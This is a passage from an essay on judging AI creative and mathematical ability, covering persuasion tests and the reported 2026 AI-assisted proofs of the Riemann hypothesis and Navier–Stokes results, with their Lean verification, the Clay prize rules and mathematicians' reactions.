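For fiction, the construct includes readers' responses but may not include the market's response. The independent group in Music Lab is a good model for testing whether people enjoy a system's stories, because its members responded to the songs without knowing which were popular. Researchers would also need to hide the author's name, given how much labels can affect ratings.

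Winning a readership is a more ambitious claim. It includes getting people to pick up the book, so sales are a relevant measure, but a noisy one. An online bookshop could reduce the noise by copying Music Lab's eight worlds. It would divide its customers into separate groups, offer them all the same books, and show each group only its own sales rankings. Strong sales in most of the groups would be much better evidence of a system's ability than a single bestseller.

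For a company, it is hard to tell who or what caused the uptake. Customers who came to Andon Market because Luna had chosen good stock are evidence of Luna's ability, but those who came because they had read about a shop run by AI aren't. If Luna had designed a campaign that brought people in, that would count, since promotion is part of running a shop. Repeat purchases are probably the best simple measure, because curiosity wears off after the first visit.

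### Is persuading people an ability?

Someone who accepts all this might still object that persuading others is itself an ability. On this view, a mathematician who can't convince colleagues lacks a relevant ability, so the measure should include citations and acceptance.

Heegner's case partly supports the objection. A clearer writer with the same proof would probably have convinced people sooner, and clear explanation is a skill that people can learn and be tested on. But better writing wouldn't have supplied experts who knew Weber's book, or made Heegner an established professor. In the finance experiment, every reviewer received the same paper, so differences in the writing can't explain the gap of 42 percentage points in rejections. Likewise, a song that did well in one world and badly in another was equally persuasive in both.

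Persuasion is a real ability, but how widely other people accept a piece of work is a poor measure of it when reputation and chance also affect acceptance. A better test would control for both. Researchers could ask several AI systems to explain the same correct proof, remove the systems' names and randomly assign mathematicians to read the explanations. They could then record how many readers understood the argument and how long it took them.

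Tests of persuasiveness should include flawed proofs as well as correct ones, since a system that can make anything convincing is dangerous to rely on. Suppose readers accept 80% of system A's correct proofs and 10% of its flawed ones, while for system B they accept 95% and 60%. B is more persuasive, but if half of each system's proofs are correct, an accepted proof from A is correct 89% of the time and one from B only 61% of the time. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to the First Proof problem on stochastic equations was polished but faulty, and many non-experts would have given it credit for persuasion.

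Csikszentmihalyi describes a related skill that may matter more for AI. Creative people, he says, internalise their field's standards and use them to discard weak ideas before anyone else sees them. Asked how he had made so many discoveries, the chemist Linus Pauling answered that you have a lot of ideas and "throw away the bad ones". Researchers could test this skill by having a system rank 100 stories or conjectures it has written, then comparing its ranking with those of experts who judged the work independently. A system that does this well could produce thousands of ideas and show people only a few, instead of leaving readers to sort them.

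## How have mathematicians received AI proofs?

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and specialists certified it as correct the next day, though understanding it may take months. The Clay Mathematics Institute, the American foundation behind the Millennium Prize problems, can't award its $1 million prize for the proof before December 2028 unless it changes its rules.

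### What the computers checked

Alpöge posted only a four-page note with the 17 million lines of Lean. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was already 98 or 99% sure the proof was right, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* But he warned that people have to make sure a Lean proof establishes the statement they care about.

The Riemann hypothesis says that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Suppose someone writing it in Lean accidentally restricted the statement to numbers with a real part above 1. The restricted statement would be true simply because the zeta function has no zeros there, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

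Alpöge used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that other people had already added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge and Claude had proved matched Mathlib's version.

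HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the other checks. All 175,187 files compiled. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in the hypothesis, or something equivalent, as an assumption. Sutherland also used proof checkers written separately from Lean, in case Lean had a bug. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in about three minutes. A third stopped on five files that exceeded its limit on computing steps, then accepted them after he raised the limit.

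The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors. A physics graduate student attracted a large online following by claiming that the code didn't prove the hypothesis, but Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) reports that, according to the experts, everything has held up.

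These checks establish that the hypothesis follows from the axioms. They don't identify the main idea among the 17 million lines, or show how much of the argument is new and who thought of it. Human formalisation projects often give readers more help. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, a map of all the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Alpöge's release had only the four-page note to guide readers.

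### What is known about the argument

The note explains the strategy, and Zvi quotes much of it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 to prove a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov needed to show that a certain set of points can't be too large. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, where a point at which it vanishes ten times over counts as ten zeros. So if we can build a polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes ten times over at every point in the set, the set has at most ten points. In general, if a polynomial of degree d vanishes m times over at every point in the set, the set has at most d/m points.

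The usual way to check the multiplicity is to differentiate the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge instead used a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift corresponds to one extra degree of multiplicity. Claude worked out that a weighted count of the primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

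Alpöge's account is a sketch, and he says he hasn't mastered the whole proof. He chose the direction, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his description of Claude's parts of the proof comes from a machine-written summary, and that he warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

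### From a correct proof to a prize

Nobody can apply for a Millennium Prize. The institute watches what mathematicians make of a solution and, under Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), proceeds as follows:

1. A qualifying outlet must publish a complete solution. This normally means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. The institute may relax the conditions if experts in the field advise it that a published solution is probably correct.
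2. At least two years must pass, during which mathematicians examine the solution rigorously.
3. The solution must achieve general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. As evidence, the institute may consider articles and books about it, conferences that discuss it and awards that recognise it.
4. The institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If it does, a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area, examines it and reports back.
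5. The institute decides whether to award the prize, and to whom. It pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can recommend including the people who had them.

The certificate for the Riemann proof might help with the first step, since it gives experts excellent reason to advise that the solution is correct. It doesn't shorten the second step, and the third depends on whether mathematicians take up the proof. The process was slow even for a human proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award in 2010.

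By 23 November the institute had labelled both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem "Active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and had awarded no prize for either. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann announcement historic, but said in December that the institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Bridson as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They allow the institute to divide the money between several people, but don't mention cases where a machine did much of the work.

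### A 940-page draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another attempt appeared online, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a version of the hypothesis that covers a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading the draft for months, and he and Masullo had expected to spend another year on it.

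They released it early because of Alpöge's proof. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Conrad feared that if they said nothing, people would conclude that human creativity now required AI. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940 pages on a blog and asked other mathematicians to check them.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the argument with the help of various AI models. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy could work. Conrad had described the proof as credible and without major gaps, but Masullo had never called it finished, and said it was not ready to be submitted or circulated. A note on page 522 of the draft is a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The draft is therefore not yet a proof, although Masullo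 may still complete it.

Alpöge's proof was almost unreadable, but it was complete, so readers could rely on it to know whether the hypothesis was true. Masullo's proof was incomplete but written for people to read. Readers who remembered that it could be wrong might, for the moment, learn more from it about why the hypothesis was true.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The official statement lists four ways to win the prize. Two are proofs that the fluid stays smooth. The other two are proofs that it can break down, and these allow a smooth outside force to act on it.

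On 8 September, OpenAI announced proofs of both versions of breakdown. Its system had shown that a fluid at rest can develop a singularity under such a force while the fluid's energy remains finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

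The night before, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced similar results for related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They had also used AI, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, where they kept their drafts. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, and alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic.

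Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had come first, but denied having seen any of it before they released it. Infobae reported at the time that OpenAI couldn't rule out that anonymised data from people's use of its products had helped train its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, including through training. People outside the company can't check this because they have no access to the model or its training data.

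Both teams also owed much to earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach of using an outside force to make a fluid break down. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention them, but its paper cited them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result as a milestone but stressed that it followed a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Scientific American quoted Córdoba as saying he was "a little bit in shock".

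Where the strategy came from affects what the theorem shows about AI, as it did when ProofCouncil borrowed from Schwartz, but not whether the theorem is true. The citations make it unlikely that OpenAI's system produced the strategy unaided. Outsiders can't tell from the available evidence whether another team's unpublished drafts played any part.

The dispute may also affect who gets the prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim it, but nobody applies for the prize, so the institute could still consider OpenAI's result or recognise Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper concluding that the fluid can break down with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. The institute may therefore have two solutions to consider, although Buckmaster and Alpöge had yet to release a data file that readers need to check a key step,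 according to Hindustan Times.

### A paper that doesn't match its certificate

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof was not a translation of the paper's, although readers would naturally assume it was. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

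If a computer has checked the Lean proof, the theorem is safe, but the check gives readers no assurance about the paper, which is the version they would study. A mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma as carefully as if the Lean proof didn't exist. Comparing a paper with its formal version takes experts, since Lean checks only the code.

At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised the AI companies for publishing papers that people can hardly read and for keeping details secret. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

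OpenAI handled another Millennium problem differently. In October it announced that a model had proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to put physicists' theory of certain forces on a firm mathematical footing, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a group of physicists examined it. On 10 November the group reported that the construction satisfied the Wightman axioms, a standard set of requirements for such a theory. The other half, about the masses of the particles, remains open. Having experts examine a proof first may spare mathematicians another unreadable release, but in the meantime nobody else could judge the work.

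### The case against using problems as tests

The Millennium problems weren't meant to test machines. When the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes said they were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. People later began treating them as milestones for AI, and AI companies competed to reach them.

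A letter from Fields medallists, dated 11 September 2026 and initially signed by 25 people, calls the use of mathematical problems as benchmarks harmful. This is different from calling the test invalid. The Riemann hypothesis was in some ways an unusually good test, because so many people had named it in advance. As Zvi notes, sceptics could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, and that explanation is much less convincing for this one. But testers also have to consider the effects of a test, which Salaudeen and colleagues call consequential validity, because a test can measure an ability well and still damage the field its problems come from.

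The objection comes from a view of what mathematics is for. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, not by meeting a "production quota" of theorems and proofs. On this view, a famous problem is valuable mainly because of what people invent and learn while trying to solve it. A company that treats the problem as a yes-or-no test gets its answer as soon as a proof compiles, and has no particular reason to keep studying the problem.

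Terence Tao made the point more sharply after Alpöge's announcement. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did. He compared it to strip-mining, which extracts everything of value and leaves the land barren. In 2026 Tao has also made proposals about digesting the new results and the scarcity of good problems. Scarcity matters because a good problem has to be hard enough to force people to find new ideas, but not so hard that they make no progress, and recognising one can take years.

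The events of the autumn provide some evidence of harm. After nearly 12 years of work, Masullo had to expose an unfinished draft to public criticism. He had avoided AI partly because he didn't fully trust it with his ideas, and Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI will do little to reassure others who feel the same. If mathematicians respond by keeping their work to themselves, they will lose some of the informal exchange that often leads to new ideas.

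Much of this harm, however, seems to come from how companies compete and publish, not from trying to solve the problems. Before announcing a solution, a company could tell people known to be working on the problem and wait until it had a readable proof. That would have helped Masullo, but not a student who had hoped to make a name by spending ten years on the Riemann hypothesis, a plan that is now much less promising.

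The image of barren land is also too strong, because mathematicians often keep working on a theorem after it has been proved. They proved the prime number theorem in 1896 using complex numbers, and many doubted that it could be proved without them. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that didn't use complex numbers, and Selberg received a Fields Medal the following year. When nobody can follow the first proof of a theorem, mathematicians still have plenty of reason to look for another.

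### Is a theorem worth having if nobody understands it?

Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician who writes for general readers, doubts that the Riemann proof is mathematics. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is an achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering. That is fair if climbing is the point. But the helicopter in her comparison does reach the top, and a claim that an AI system can prove theorems requires only that it reach a proof.

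Mathematicians can also use the theorem without understanding its proof. For many decades they have published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised version for Dirichlet's functions, so many of these results no longer need the assumption.

One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. To test a number n, a computer does a short calculation with each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. If the generalised hypothesis is true and n isn't prime, at least one of these calculations will show that it isn't. A 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 calculations. The test is now certain to give the right answer, even if its user knows nothing about theta lifts. The practical gain is small here, because since 2002 mathematicians have had another reasonably fast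 test that doesn't need the hypothesis. But the same reasoning applies to large parts of number theory, where many results had no such alternative.

A defender of Thurston's view could accept all this and reply that mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true and knew what would follow from it, but lacked an explanation. Maynard seems to feel both sides, since he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and that nobody yet fully understood it.

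AI might also help to provide the explanation. The models that found problems in Masullo's draft within hours could evidently make some sense of 940 pages of difficult mathematics. But finding a gap is easier than explaining why a proof works, and Alpöge's distrust of his own machine-written summary suggests that AI was still weak at explanation in November. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, didn't think any human had been about to find this proof, but he expects there will be simpler ways to prove it (Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). By 25 November researchers had begun work on shorter versions, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*.

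### Who has built on AI results?

Mathematicians have already built on several AI results, which suggests that the results taught them something. They adapted the method of the unit distance proof within a week. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a well-known logic problem. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

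The Riemann proof is probably the most important case. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published work related to Stepanov's method as part of its large release. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the generalised hypothesis by 16 November. An AI result therefore seems to have contributed, within six weeks, to the solution of the most famous problem in mathematics. But Alpöge was an expert at a rival company, working with a model that the public can't use, so the case doesn't show that mathematicians elsewhere can learn as much from such papers, or as quickly.

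OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis together with its full Riemann proof. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put together. The full proof looked completely different to Keating at first glance, so experience with the quasi-Riemann proof may be of limited help in reading it.
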